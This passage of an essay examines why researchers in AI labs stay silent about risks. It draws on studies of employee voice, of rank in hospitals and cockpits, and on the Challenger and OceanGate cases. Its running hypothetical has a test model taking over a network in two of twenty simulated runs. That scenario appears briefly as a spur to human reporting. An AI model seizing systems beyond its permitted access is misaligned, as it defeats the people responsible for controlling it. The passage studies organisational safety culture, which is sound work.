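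Burris's results affect two parts of the model. Poor ratings make speaking up worse for the researcher, and a manager's reluctance to back the idea lowers p. The survey alone could not show that challenging a boss causes a bad rating, since people who are struggling may have more to complain about. The experiments help show cause, but Nieberle and Fladerer point out a weakness in experiments of this kind. Typically a manager proposes a plan, and an employee objects and offers another, so the manager may dislike being contradicted rather than hearing about a problem. For Ines the difference hardly matters, because even the most neutral account of the two runs contradicts Tomas.

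The review also found that managers were more likely to back an idea that was important and took little effort to carry out. Delaying a release is important but very expensive. An employee who wants a clearer warning in the user guide may therefore have a good chance of success (p), while one who wants to stop the launch has a poor one, even if both are equally right about the danger. Asking for more raises V but can lower p enough to cancel the benefit.

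### When speaking up earns respect

The evidence so far suggests that Ines is right to be careful, but in *Speaking up and moving up*, a survey and two experiments, Weiss and Morrison (2019) found that people gave higher status to employees who spoke up than to those who did not. Participants thought the speakers were more confident and competent in all three studies, and more helpful and concerned for others in two of them. Morrison had co-written the interview study of silence, so the finding challenged an idea she had done much to establish.

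The result applies to more than pleasant suggestions. Roberto (2019), in *Does Speaking Up Help or Harm Your Career?*, quotes the paper's conclusion that employees in the experiments gained status when they raised a concern or challenged a superior's view. If colleagues in AI labs react the same way, researchers who disclose risks lose little respect or even gain it, and many others are staying silent out of a mistaken fear.

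The model leaves out respect for speaking at all, because Ines gains status only if her colleagues decide that she was right. If a fixed amount of this respect were added, anything above 3 would make her speak in the first example. The remedy would also change, since a lab could simply tell its staff that colleagues respect people who raise concerns, provided that this was true there.

Burris's findings and those of Weiss and Morrison conflict less than they seem to. Burris found that challengers did worse than people who spoke in support of the boss, whereas Weiss and Morrison compared people who spoke up with people who stayed silent. An employee who objects might therefore rank above a silent colleague and below an enthusiastic one. If Ines could also win favor by telling Tomas how impressive the new model is, the comparison with silence leaves out the favor she gives up by raising the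 problem. The studies also measured different outcomes. A boss can respect an employee's courage and still rate her performance poorly, and co-workers can admire someone whom the boss has stopped inviting to meetings. Ines needs Tomas for her training and probably for her computing budget, so his opinion may matter more to her than that of ten admiring peers.

In most studies in Nieberle and Fladerer's review, employees who spoke up more tended to get better performance ratings, which is consistent with Weiss and Morrison. But researchers usually measured speaking up with questionnaires about suggestions for improvement, even when their theories also covered warnings. Many also took all their measurements at one time. A manager who already thinks well of an employee is likely to remember her comments as constructive, so the manager's good opinion may cause the high score for speaking up rather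 than result from it.

Research on speaking up often distinguishes making suggestions, called promotive voice, from warning of problems, called prohibitive voice. Harju and Tims (2026), in *Stand out, speak out*, followed 585 employees of a large financial organization during their first six months in teams without a leader. As people made more suggestions, they felt their status rise, but they felt no such rise when they pointed out more problems. Feeling that they had higher status also led people to make more suggestions later. The study measured employees' own impressions of their status, which may differ from their colleagues' views.

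McClean and colleagues (2018) found that the speaker's gender also mattered. As Nieberle and Fladerer summarize the study, men who made suggestions gained status among their co-workers, who then more often saw them as leaders. Women who made suggestions did not get the same benefit, and neither did people who pointed out problems. Ines is a woman with a problem to report, so on this evidence she should expect little or no gain. This doesn't mean she should expect a loss, but the missing gain can still change her decision. In the example where L was 3, reducing G from 2 to 0 lowers the total from +0.5 to −0.1, so she stays silent.

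Women may not always be at a disadvantage when they speak up, however. A later study by McClean and colleagues (2022), covered in the same review, found that managers thought women more competent when they spoke in ways that defied stereotypes, for example by being assertive about the task. A fixed penalty for women would therefore be a mistake in the model. It is safer to conclude that people can be rewarded differently for saying the same thing about the same test, and a lab that asks only whether "staff" feel able to speak may miss this.

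A team that admires boldness could also respect a bold warning. Weiss and Morrison's speakers gained status partly because they seemed confident, and it takes some nerve to walk into Tomas's office and say "We can't release this." An honest version of what Ines knows would be much more hesitant, and such a team might dismiss it even though it is more accurate than the bold warning. If Ines overstated her case and the password turned out to be the cause, she would have made the kind of confident, checkable claim that Tenney and her colleagues found people punish. The norm would do most harm to researchers who report their uncertainty correctly, and a study that counted only whether people spoke would not detect that harm.

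Ines could reduce the risk by asking Tomas what he makes of the two runs, since Nieberle and Fladerer report that managers were more receptive to a challenge that an employee phrased as a question. She could also find an ally. The Mendoza School of Business describes research in which people who publicly endorsed a colleague's contribution and credited them gained status themselves and raised the colleague's status too. The researchers began by giving 1,188 people the transcript of a meeting held by a sales team. According to the review, the benefit held for women and men and for problems as well as suggestions. This makes the research more relevant to Ines than most favorable findings about speaking up, although she would have to persuade the ally first.

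### Fear, habit and problems nobody notices

In the model, Ines calculates calmly, but people with bad news often don't. Milliken and colleagues compare the choice to an expected-utility calculation but argue that such a calculation leaves out fear. Frightened people more easily remember things that justify their fear, so they may overestimate the danger. Suppose Ines would really lose 3 by being wrong, but the jokes about last spring make her think she would lose 8. Given the invented numbers, she should speak, but she stays silent because she misjudges her own team.

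Speaking up can be unpleasant even when it goes well. *The Social Aftershocks of Voice* (Welsh et al., 2022) used two experiments and a daily study of employees and their co-workers to test how people feel afterwards. Making a suggestion left people proud, while raising a problem left them anxious about how others would respond. Nieberle and Fladerer note that encouragement from a manager reduced the anxiety, and another study in their review found that raising a problem in a meeting brought some immediate relief. The review also reports that when managers responded to an idea by handing the work to the person who raised it, that person became overloaded, regretted speaking and spoke up less afterwards. Tomas could take Ines's warning seriously, but if he told her to check the network herself by Thursday, she might not raise the next problem she found.

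Other people stay silent without weighing anything. Detert and Edmondson found that reluctance to speak does not always feel like fear. Speaking can seem risky, they write in a passage quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, "because it seems wrong or out of place." A researcher who feels this way might not be able to name a punishment she expects. She may have learned the habit under a previous boss who did punish people, and a new employer's kinder rules will not change it until she notices that they are different. *A Multi‐Level Approach to Direct and Indirect Relationships between Organizational Voice Climate* proposes that teams come to share such beliefs. If so, asking people to list their reasons for silence, as Milliken and her colleagues did, will miss some of the causes.

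The formula also puts fear and futility on a single scale, so enough hope of success can always outweigh a large risk. The work by Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan that Psych Safety summarizes gives some reason to doubt this, since speaking and silence seemed to depend on partly separate processes. A researcher with influence over Tomas might raise nine concerns with him and still hide the tenth because it frightens her. The model is most useful for working out which conditions would have to change, and should not be used to predict what a particular person will do.

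It also leaves out rank, which researchers have studied in hospitals and cockpits, and how much more people stand to lose by reporting their own mistakes. A larger gap is that it covers only people who have already recognized a problem, because no change in p or L can affect whether they notice one. If a lab's tests produce 100 worrying results, and researchers recognize 50 of them as worrying and report 60% of those, managers hear about 30. If the lab made speaking so safe that researchers reported 80%, managers would hear about 40, but the 50 that nobody recognized would still go unreported.

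## What studies in hospitals and cockpits show about rank and speaking up

Hospitals and airlines are good places to study how rank affects people's willingness to give a warning. Everyone on a ward or in a cockpit knows who is in charge, so researchers don't have to guess who has status. They can stage an error in a simulator and watch who objects, instead of relying on people's memories of whether they spoke up. Both industries also keep detailed records of what went wrong, including recordings of what pilots said before a crash, while AI companies give outsiders very little information of this kind.

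### Why a low error count can be a bad sign

Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, compared eight hospital units and found higher rates of detected drug errors in units whose members thought more highly of their nurse manager and their unit. She had expected well-led units to make fewer drug errors.

She concluded that the number of detected errors depends on how many errors people make and on how willing they are to report them. Where errors have serious consequences, willingness may matter more. In simplified form:

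errors detected = errors made × share that come to light

Suppose staff on a well-run ward make 20 errors a month and report 80% of them, while staff on a second ward, who are afraid to speak up, make 40 and report only 20%. The hospital's records would show 16 errors on the first ward and 8 on the second. An administrator who looked only at these totals would conclude that the second ward was safer, even though its staff made twice as many errors.

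Nurses' comments to Edmondson fit this explanation. In her 1999 paper on work teams, she quotes a nurse who said the drugs were so toxic that "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager". A nurse on another team in the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!" According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, managers of the punitive units tended to wear business suits, while managers of the open ones often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes with staff. Edmondson told the magazine that these differences were characteristic of small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, rather than of the whole hospital. If labs are similar, a company-wide survey could hide the problem on Tomas's team by averaging its answers with those of a much safer team.

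Eight units is a very small sample, and the better-led ones may have had sicker patients or actually made more mistakes. But there is other evidence that staff reports can miss almost all errors. *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors*, a study of a psychiatric hospital, cites earlier work at Brigham and Women's Hospital in which independent reviewers found about 1,000 medication errors for every one that staff reported. Many of those errors were probably trivial, and staff can't report what they haven't noticed, so the ratio doesn't show how many errors went unreported because staff were afraid.

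Similarly, a lab that hears of two worrying results in a year can't tell from that number whether its models are safe or its researchers are keeping quiet. It could try to find out by planting known problems in test logs. If researchers reported 8 of 20 planted problems, the lab might guess that they report about 40% of real ones too, so 12 genuine reports would suggest about 30 genuine problems. That estimate would be too low if real problems were harder to spot than planted ones, or more embarrassing to a team leader. The lab would also have to ask people afterwards whether they had noticed the planted problems, to distinguish those who kept quiet from those who missed them.

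### Safe teams and confident teams

For her 1999 study, Edmondson moved from hospitals to an office furniture maker, where she surveyed 427 members of 51 teams about psychological safety and learning behavior. Learning behavior includes asking for help, seeking feedback and discussing errors. Psychological safety alone accounted for 63% of the differences between teams in learning behavior. That figure is probably inflated, because the same people answered both sets of questions and a contented team may rate itself highly on everything. When managers outside the team rated its learning behavior instead, the share was still 35%.

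Teams that reported more learning behavior also got better performance ratings from the people who received their work. Once Edmondson controlled for learning behavior, psychological safety no longer significantly predicted performance, as she would expect if safety helps a team mainly by letting its members learn from one another. But she collected the survey data at roughly one time, so the teams might also have felt safe because they were doing well.

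In the same study, Edmondson measured how strongly members believed in their team, with statements such as "this team can do anything we set out to accomplish". More confident teams showed more learning behavior, with a correlation of 0.50, which is the opposite of what we would expect if confidence made people hide problems. In the members' own ratings, most of this link disappeared once she accounted for psychological safety, but it did not turn negative.

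This counts against a simple version of the hypothesis, that any confident team keeps quiet. It is weaker evidence about teams that admire confident individuals, because members of a furniture team may trust one another's skill and still think poorly of a colleague who brags. Edmondson also didn't measure whether the teams' confidence was justified, so her result can't show what overconfidence does.

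### Rank and the leader's manner

In *Making it safe*, Nembhard and Edmondson (2006) asked whether low rank makes people feel less safe speaking up, and whether leaders can change that. They surveyed 1,440 staff (46% of those they contacted) in 23 neonatal intensive care units in the United States and Canada. Doctors there depend on nurses and respiratory therapists, who see more of the daily care of premature and very sick babies. The survey asked, for example, whether people in the unit could bring up problems and tough issues.

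Doctors felt safest, followed by nurses and then respiratory therapists. But the correlation between professional status and psychological safety was only 0.15, so status accounted for about 2% of the differences between individuals. The gap also varied between units, and in some, doctors and nurses felt almost equally safe.

Leaders' behavior explained part of this variation. Nembhard and Edmondson introduced the term "leader inclusiveness" for words and actions that invite and appreciate other people's contributions. They had nurses and therapists rate the doctors' inclusiveness because doctors might overrate themselves. In units where the doctors were rated one point higher on a seven-point scale, average psychological safety was 0.53 points higher, and inclusiveness accounted for 55% of the differences between units. The gap between doctors and everyone else was also smaller in units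 with more inclusive doctors.

The 55% and the 2% are not directly comparable, because the 55% comes from averages for whole units, which smooth out most of the differences between individuals. Among individuals, the correlation between inclusiveness and safety was 0.29, or about 8% of the variation. Manner still matters more than rank, but by much less than the 27 times that a comparison of 55% with 2% would imply. Carnegie Mellon University's account of a later survey in 12 intensive care units also describes leader inclusiveness as playing a key role.

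These surveys can't show that a doctor who becomes more inviting will make nurses feel safer, because nurses who already feel safe may judge their doctors more kindly. Nembhard and Edmondson also measured how engaged people were in improving the unit's work, which is quite different from telling a doctor he is about to make a mistake.

Barzallo Salazar and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up*, tested that situation directly. They taught 55 medical students to burn tissue before cutting it on a keyhole surgery simulator. Each student then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation to remove a fallopian tube. For 28 randomly chosen students, the surgeon followed an encouraging script with lines such as "Your opinion is important." The other 27 heard lines such as "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." The operation was otherwise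 the same. At one point the surgeon told the student to cut without burning first.

The researchers counted students as speaking up only if they questioned the order and did not cut. In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 students spoke up (82%), compared with 8 of 27 in the discouraged group (30%). The size of the effect is uncertain because the groups were small, but a rough calculation puts the difference between 30 and 75 percentage points. Since the researchers assigned the scripts at random, the surgeon's manner is by far the best explanation for the difference.

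The trial had no group with an ordinary surgeon who neither invited questions nor forbade them, so it can't show how much of the 52-point gap came from encouragement and how much from rudeness. If most surgeons are already polite, teaching them to be more welcoming might have a much smaller effect. Five of the encouraged students also failed to challenge the order, although they had learned the correct sequence shortly before.

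A more recent simulation also found that trainees often, but not always, challenge a senior clinician. In the first exercise of *A multi-institution longitudinal randomised control trial of speaking up*, 37 of 50 students challenged an anesthetist and 13 did not. Students at one of the two schools spoke up significantly more often than students at the other. The trial was designed to test training, but this difference suggests that people may bring habits of speaking up or staying silent from the place where they learned their profession.

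### Who stays silent on an aircraft

In January 1989 an engine failed on a British Midland flight to Belfast, and the pilots shut down the working one by mistake. Passengers and cabin crew could see flames coming from the engine that was still running, but nobody told the pilots. The plane crashed beside a motorway near Kegworth, and 47 people died. A HuffPost article on silence among aircrew recounts the accident and quotes investigators who believed the cabin crew could have prevented it.

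In *Silence That May Kill*, Bienefeld and Grote (2012) surveyed 1,751 crew members of a European airline. On average, the crew members said they had stayed silent in half of the situations in which they could have spoken up. Age, gender and length of service made no apparent difference. According to HuffPost, the airline gave its crews far more safety training than was usual in the industry.

The table shows the results by rank, taken from *Speaking Up?* (2017), a blog post that reproduces the study's figures. A purser is the chief flight attendant. Crew members rated how often they spoke up about safety, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). They then explained why they had not spoken up on one occasion, and most gave several reasons.

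| | Captains | First officers | Pursers | Flight attendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 261 | 334 | 307 | 849 |
| Average rating for speaking up | 87 | 31 | 28 | 58 |
| *Reasons for silence* | | | | |
| Damaging a relationship | 53% | 43% | 15% | 42% |
| Punishment | 0% | 23% | 67% | 81% |
| Futility | 0% | 33% | 23% | 51% |
| A bad label | 3% | 29% | 21% | 6% |
| Status differences | 0% | 11% | 20% | 40% |
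| Safety conflicting with efficiency | 21% | 14% | 70% | 29% |
| Time pressure | 20% | 11% | 41% | 13% |
| Lack of experience | 14% | 13% | 3% | 0% |

Captains spoke up most, as expected, since nobody on board outranks them. Flight attendants, who have the lowest rank, spoke up about twice as often as first officers and pursers, so silence does not simply increase as rank falls below captain. Pursers carry messages between the cabin and the cockpit and have to keep the service running, and 70% of them mentioned a conflict between safety and efficiency. Their counterpart in a lab might be a manager who passes test results to executives and is also responsible for the launch date, whom we would miss by asking only whether junior staff feel free to speak.

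Ines probably has most in common with the first officers, who work beside a more senior member of their own profession and depend on that person's goodwill. Only 23% mentioned punishment, but 43% feared damaging a relationship and 29% feared getting a bad label, almost the same share as among the office workers Milliken and her colleagues interviewed. A rule against retaliation would do little for most first officers, because a captain who likes them less has not broken any rule. Looking timid is again not among the reasons listed.

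All these figures depend on people's memory and honesty. Someone who stayed silent out of laziness may prefer to remember being afraid. Some people do admit to laziness, however. In *Cabin crew members' silence*, Ceken and Unsal interviewed 21 flight attendants and found nearly the same reasons for silence as Bienefeld and Grote, plus some others, including laziness.

A second study, *Speaking Up in Ad Hoc Multiteam Systems* (Bienefeld and Grote, 2014), surveyed 1,490 aircrew and compared warnings within a team with warnings from one team to another. Within a team, people of higher status felt safer, which helped explain why they spoke up more. Pursers' willingness to raise a problem with the cockpit depended on how safe they felt among their own cabin crew, not on how safe they felt with the pilots. If this also holds in labs, a safety tester may find it easier to challenge the product team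 when her own colleagues are supportive.

More recent evidence suggests that the problem persists. *Evolving social challenges for aircrew and the need for regulatory response* (Jorens and Valcke, 2025) presents an anonymous survey of European pilots and cabin crew. According to the Irish Examiner's *Europe's air safety at risk amid cost-cutting and staff pressures, study warns*, more than half did not feel able to modify management's instructions on safety grounds, and about 30% of pilots were sometimes reluctant to take safety decisions for fear of harming their careers. The newspaper describes a decline since 2014, when 82% of pilots felt able to modify instructions. The decline may be smaller than it looks, because the earlier figure covers only pilots and the newer one seems to include cabin crew. People with grievances may also have been more eager to answer the new survey, which unions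 and employers' organizations distributed.

### Crashes in which somebody spoke

In *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) examined cockpit transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018 and found that the crew had spoken up about a hazard in all but two. This suggests that silence alone does not explain most crashes, although HuffPost reports that American investigators blamed first officers' reluctance to contradict captains for 84% of 37 accidents linked to crew error.

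These findings conflict less than they appear to. Noort and colleagues counted an accident as a case of speaking up if anyone in the cockpit mentioned any danger at any point, so a first officer who mentioned the weather but said nothing about the captain's flying would count. The transcripts also don't record what people noticed and kept to themselves. Speaking up was often not enough to prevent these accidents, but the sample leaves out every flight on which a warning worked, so it can't be used to estimate how often speaking up prevents one.

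In some cases the warning came too late or the crew could do nothing, but in others nobody acted on it. Before one crash, a flight engineer warned twice about low airspeed while the rest of the crew were looking for a light near the runway. Flight Safety Foundation describes a flight on which chemicals in the hold were giving off fumes and heating the cabin floor. A flight attendant kept reporting that conditions were getting worse, but neither pilot took the reports seriously. The captain began to accept that the problem might be more serious only when a first officer who was traveling on the plane confirmed the reports.

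Poor listening also made further warnings less common, according to Noort and colleagues, although it explained only about 4% of the differences between accidents. They measured culture with a national index of power distance, the extent to which people accept that power is unequal. A score 50 points higher, about half the scale, lowered by about a third the odds that a given remark by a junior crew member was a warning. The index is a crude measure because it describes the airline's home country, not the people in the cockpit, but it is the closest any of these studies comes to testing a norm that a whole group shares.

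However, the norm is deference, and a lab can admire boldness without being deferential. Ines may argue freely with Tomas about mathematics and still be afraid to ask for a delay.

### What carries over to AI labs

These researchers studied rank and how leaders treat people, which are both different from boldness. None of them varied what a team admired. The surgeon who discouraged speaking up was domineering, but he might have been very cautious. Tomas could be warm and eager for questions and still be famous for a huge bet.

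The errors differ too. Barzallo Salazar and colleagues' students knew the right order of steps, so they could be nearly certain that the surgeon was wrong. In surgery, such a mistake usually becomes obvious within minutes. Ines doesn't know whether her two runs show a dangerous capability or a leaked password, and even after a full investigation, experts might disagree for years about how much the capability matters. Someone who warns about an AI risk and the colleagues who judge her may never find out whether she was right. In the model from the previous section, she could suffer immediately for speaking up and wait indefinitely for the respect.

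Of the 27 students who heard the harsh script, 19 did not object even to an obvious error, so clearer evidence might not be enough to make Ines speak. Encouragement might also do less for her than it did for the students who received it, because an invitation to speak doesn't tell her what the two runs mean.

Three differences suggest that people in labs are more likely to stay silent than people in cockpits and hospitals. Pilots can die in the crashes they fail to prevent, and Noort and colleagues expected this extreme personal risk to make crews speak up, but Ines will be at home when the model is released. The students would have had to make the bad cut themselves, whereas Ines can stay silent by doing nothing. Nurses don't usually become doctors, but Ines hopes to rise in the same hierarchy as Tomas and needs his help.

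Other differences should make speaking easier. Ines has two days instead of a few seconds. She can check her reasoning with a friend, put her concern in writing and choose a moment when Tomas is alone. Researchers also expect to argue about evidence, and contradicting a senior colleague is more normal for them than for a student in an operating room. It is hard to say whether these advantages outweigh the differences that make speaking harder, so the percentages from hospitals and airlines should not be used to predict how many researchers would stay silent.

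The surgical trial's design could be adapted to test the hypothesis about boldness. Researchers would review a model's test results, which would contain a planted problem, shortly before an invented release date. The leader would be equally friendly and invite questions in both groups, but would tell one group about a colleague who ignored the doubters and succeeded, and the other about a colleague who caught a serious error. If fewer people reported the problem after the first story, that would show that admiration for boldness has an effect separate from those of rank and rudeness. Half of each group could receive an obvious problem and the other half an ambiguous one, to test whether the story matters more when nobody can be sure. The experiment would need about 80 people for each story to have a good chance of detecting a fall in reporting from 80% to 60%, and considerably more to compare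 the two kinds of problem.

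## How silence spreads and warnings lose force on the way up

If Ines keeps quiet, someone else may still report the two runs, since several people can usually read a test log. Whether a lab can reasonably hope for this depends on why the others stay silent.

### Ten witnesses and one norm

Suppose ten people see the same flaw and each has a 10% chance of mentioning it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one speaks is about 65%. But if they follow a shared norm, so that either all of them speak or none do, the chance that anyone speaks is 10%. Adding ten more witnesses would raise the chance to about 88% if they decide independently, but it would stay at 10% under the shared norm. A lab therefore can't overcome a norm of silence just by letting more people see the flaw.

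Pluralistic ignorance can keep such a norm going even when hardly anyone agrees with it. Imagine that nine colleagues have also read about the two runs and are privately worried. Ines sees nine calm faces in the meeting and concludes that the others must know of an innocent explanation, and they conclude the same when they look at her.

Team members make a mistake when they treat each colleague's silence as separate evidence that nobody shares their doubt. Say Ines thinks it equally likely that all nine colleagues share her doubt or that none does. If doubters decided independently whether to speak, and each spoke 10% of the time, all nine would stay silent only 39% of the time. Hearing nothing, she should lower her estimate that they share her doubt from 50% to 28%. But if a shared norm led them all to speak or all to stay silent, and they stayed silent 90% of the time, she would learn almost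 nothing from their silence and should lower her estimate only to 47%.

A team that admires boldness may be especially prone to this error, because its members hide their doubts behind a show of confidence. Ines would then see nine people who seem sure, which would mislead her more than their silence. The theory predicts this, but the surveys of nurses and aircrew did not test it. If the prediction is right, one respected person could quickly change the meeting by admitting that the runs were puzzling. The same admission would achieve little if the others really were untroubled.

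### What managers pass on

Someone who does speak usually tells a manager, who then decides whether to tell anyone else. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are four layers of management between Ines and the person who approves the release, and that the manager at each layer passes a concern on with probability 0.7. The concern then reaches the top with probability 0.7⁴, or 24%. Removing two layers would raise this to 49%, and persuading the managers at all four layers to pass on 90% of concerns would raise it to 66%. Adding a second, independent route with the same 24% chance would give the concern a 42% chance of arriving by at least one route.

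Managers filter concerns as part of their job, because an executive who had to read about every odd test result would have time for nothing else. A good filter would let nearly all serious warnings through. But managers often have to judge how serious a warning is from a summary, and people who write summaries tend to cut the uncertainty. Ines might report that the model took over the network in two of twenty runs and that she doesn't know why. Tomas might tell his manager about two odd runs, probably caused by a leaked password. The manager might then write that testing is complete except for a minor setup problem, and all three could believe they had passed the warning on.

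Mark Keil, Jeff Smith and other researchers who study troubled software projects distinguish the mum effect, which is people's reluctance to pass on bad news, from the deaf effect, which is a manager's failure to act on it. The two need different remedies, because an anonymous form might help an employee who is afraid to speak but does nothing about a manager who has already heard and isn't interested. Software projects are a closer match for AI research than surgery is, since a project can look healthy for months while the people working on it know it is in trouble. Kroll and colleagues write that cultures of "no bad news" are widespread in information technology, along with constant rush and active concealment of risk. They expect people in the industry to recognize this description, but they don't measure how common such cultures are.

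### Challenger and the burden of proof

On the night of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, held an emergency teleconference with NASA and argued against launching Challenger the next morning (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, 2026). The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the O-rings sealing the boosters' joints could fail. They spoke up in time, to people who could have stopped the launch, but managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven astronauts died.

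The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance to explain why NASA was willing to keep flying the shuttle after engineers found eroded O-rings. In *System Effects*, she describes why the damage did not alarm them. Sometimes the next flight had little or no erosion, so they thought they had fixed the problem. Sometimes the damage was so unusual that they did not expect to see it again. Eventually erosion became so common that they took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted, and each safe return strengthened the belief that the fault was acceptable.

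By then NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing one. That record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, as is a leader's run of lucky releases. Even if every launch had carried a one in 25 chance of disaster, NASA would have had about a 38% chance of completing all 24 missions safely.

Barkett and colleagues argue that pressure from a slipping schedule also reversed the burden of proof. Engineers had once needed to show that the shuttle was safe before it could fly, but now anyone who wanted a delay had to show that it was unsafe. If the evidence puts the chance of disaster at 10%, a manager who launches only when the chance is below 1% would wait, while one who delays only when it is above 50% would launch. Neither Ines nor Tomas can prove whether the new model is safe, but by telling the company that it was ready, Tomas may have made it Ines's job to prove him wrong.

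The presidential commission that investigated Challenger criticized managers for solving problems internally instead of reporting them to every level above. Vaughan disagrees that individuals hid the bad news. She writes that everyone at NASA knew about the O-rings, and what mattered was how they defined the risk. She blames structural secrecy, her term for how the way an organization divides its work hides the seriousness of a problem from the people responsible for oversight. NASA reviewed each launch at four levels, in adversarial meetings open to all. But the higher levels relied on the project engineers' analysis, so they confirmed what the engineers had already decided. In the relay example, this would be a concern that passes through every layer and arrives at the top labeled "acceptable".

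In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of foam struck it during launch. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights, and people had grown used to that too. The investigators found much the same organizational causes as in 1986, even though NASA had changed its reviews since. Their report should not count as independent support for Vaughan, however, because she largely wrote its chapter on the subject, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*.

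Admiration for boldness plays a small part in this story. The commission mentioned NASA's "can-do" attitude, which led the agency to take on more than it had the resources to do safely. But Vaughan gives more weight to budgets, deadlines and obedience. Managers and engineers felt sure they had done everything possible because they had followed all the rules, which is not how a daring team would usually think. NASA also grounded the shuttle for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but kept flying with ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to be tolerating. Most worrying results from tests of AI models are likely to be ambiguous too.

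### Lucky escapes

Vaughan used the historical record to reconstruct what people at NASA believed. Experiments can test more directly whether a lucky escape makes people feel safer. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. In different versions, the manager's decisions led to a success, a failure or a near miss, in which only chance prevented a failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about the same as the successful one, and both quite differently from the one who failed.

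This is the near-miss finding most relevant to status, because it suggests that a leader who gambles and gets lucky can keep a reputation for good judgment.

In further experiments, people who knew about near misses chose riskier options than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that knowing about near misses made people feel less at risk, without necessarily making them think failure was less likely. If the same thing happens in labs, asking researchers how likely a failure is won't reveal it, because they might give the same estimate as last year and still be more willing to go ahead.

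Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found a similar effect with flood insurance, in a study described in ASIS International's *Prior Near Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011). About 100 people, some of them MBA students and others with a particular interest in risk, imagined they had just bought a house in a hurricane-prone area. One group learned nothing about earlier near misses, another learned of one in the previous year, and a third of near misses over three seasons. People who knew of near misses were less likely to buy insurance, including those interested in risk.

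Feeling safer after an escape is sometimes reasonable. A homeowner whose house survives a direct hit from a hurricane undamaged has learned something about the house, but has learned very little if the hurricane weakened before it arrived. Similarly, a lab has some reason to trust a model that skilled attackers have spent a year failing to misuse. It has much less reason to trust a model with an equally clean record that nobody has seriously tried to misuse.

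People can also interpret the same near miss in two ways. PreventionWeb gives the example of a house that escapes a mudslide because of where some trees happen to stand. The owner could conclude that the house is safe or that it was nearly hit. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, showed that people underestimated later dangers and took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but took more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for evacuating before a hurricane, taking a cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with different levels of expertise. Tomas could describe the overnight test as 18 good runs out of 20, while Ines could describe it as two takeovers that happened to occur in a simulation.

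Many people don't recognize a near miss. *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* reports a survey of 349 nurses at one hospital, in which only a third identified a near miss correctly. About half said they rarely or never reported near misses. Some of the confusion may be harmless, because 42% called the event a hazard, and a nurse can act on a hazard without knowing the official term.

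Tinsley attributes the failure to learn from near misses partly to bad leadership and partly to basic psychology. A study of anomalies on uncrewed NASA missions between 1989 and 2010, described in Design World, found that the agency recognized near misses more often when its leaders emphasized safety and the importance of the projects. That emphasis may not fully explain the result, because leaders may have talked about safety most after a serious failure, when everyone was already alert. Still, employees who notice when their leaders care about safety would presumably also notice if those leaders mainly celebrated launches.

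### OceanGate

The engineering case closest to the hypothesis is OceanGate, a company of about 30 people that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. In June 2023 its submersible, Titan, imploded and killed all five people aboard, including Stockton Rush, the company's co-founder and chief executive. The U.S. Coast Guard's chief investigator calls the deaths preventable in *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025). The investigators mainly blamed the way OceanGate designed, certified, maintained and inspected Titan, but also cited a toxic workplace culture.

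Rush treated breaking with convention as a sign of progress. Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan*, which reproduces the report's section on safety culture, quotes him telling a technology conference, "If you're not breaking things, you're not innovating." He also claimed that the organizations that certify vessels held back innovation. He built Titan's hull from carbon fiber, which Michigan Public (2025) describes as cheaper but weaker than the steel alloy that other builders more commonly use.

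David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, inspected the first hull and repeatedly asked for documents showing that it was sound. At a meeting in January 2018, Rush said he had hired Lochridge for his attention to detail and safety, but that Lochridge's idea of the correct way to do things was now "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take". OceanGate fired Lochridge shortly afterwards and gave him ten minutes to clear his desk. The investigators concluded that the firing signaled to the remaining senior staff that they should stifle opposing views. A dismissal that everyone sees can create a shared norm like the one in the example of the ten witnesses, because all the staff learn the same lesson at once.

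In 2022 a contractor raised concerns about Titan's navigation system and about a loud bang that passengers had heard as the submersible neared the surface. One of OceanGate's directors told her that she had a bad attitude and lacked an "explorer mindset", and added, "we're innovative and we're cowboys and a lot of people can't handle that." The company sent her home before her contract ended. The director treated her warning as a failure of nerve, which the hypothesis predicts but the studies of office workers and aircrew did not show.

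OceanGate also had lucky escapes. To save time, Rush once chose to fasten Titan's front dome with four bolts instead of the required 18, ignoring the director of engineering's objection. During a 2021 expedition, the bolts sheared and the dome fell off while the crew was lifting Titan onto a ship, but nobody was hurt. After the 2022 expedition, OceanGate did not act on hull sensor data that the investigators thought should have prompted action.

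The company also exaggerated its record of success. Titan's dive total included 49 dives made by a hull the company had scrapped. The new hull had made only 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 meters, before OceanGate took passengers in it to the Titanic at 3,840 meters. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing similarly argued to regulators that a new subsystem on the 737 MAX was safe because it had worked on a military tanker, although the airliner's version differed in important ways. An AI company would make the same mistake if it treated an old model's safety record as evidence that a more capable model was safe.

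CBS News quotes the investigators' finding that Rush's overconfidence influenced staff, contractors and passengers, and that people ignored or played down safety concerns as a result. Cheng and her colleagues produced a similar spread of overconfidence in the laboratory. But the investigators worked from testimony and documents after five people had died, and nobody had measured how confident the staff were beforehand.

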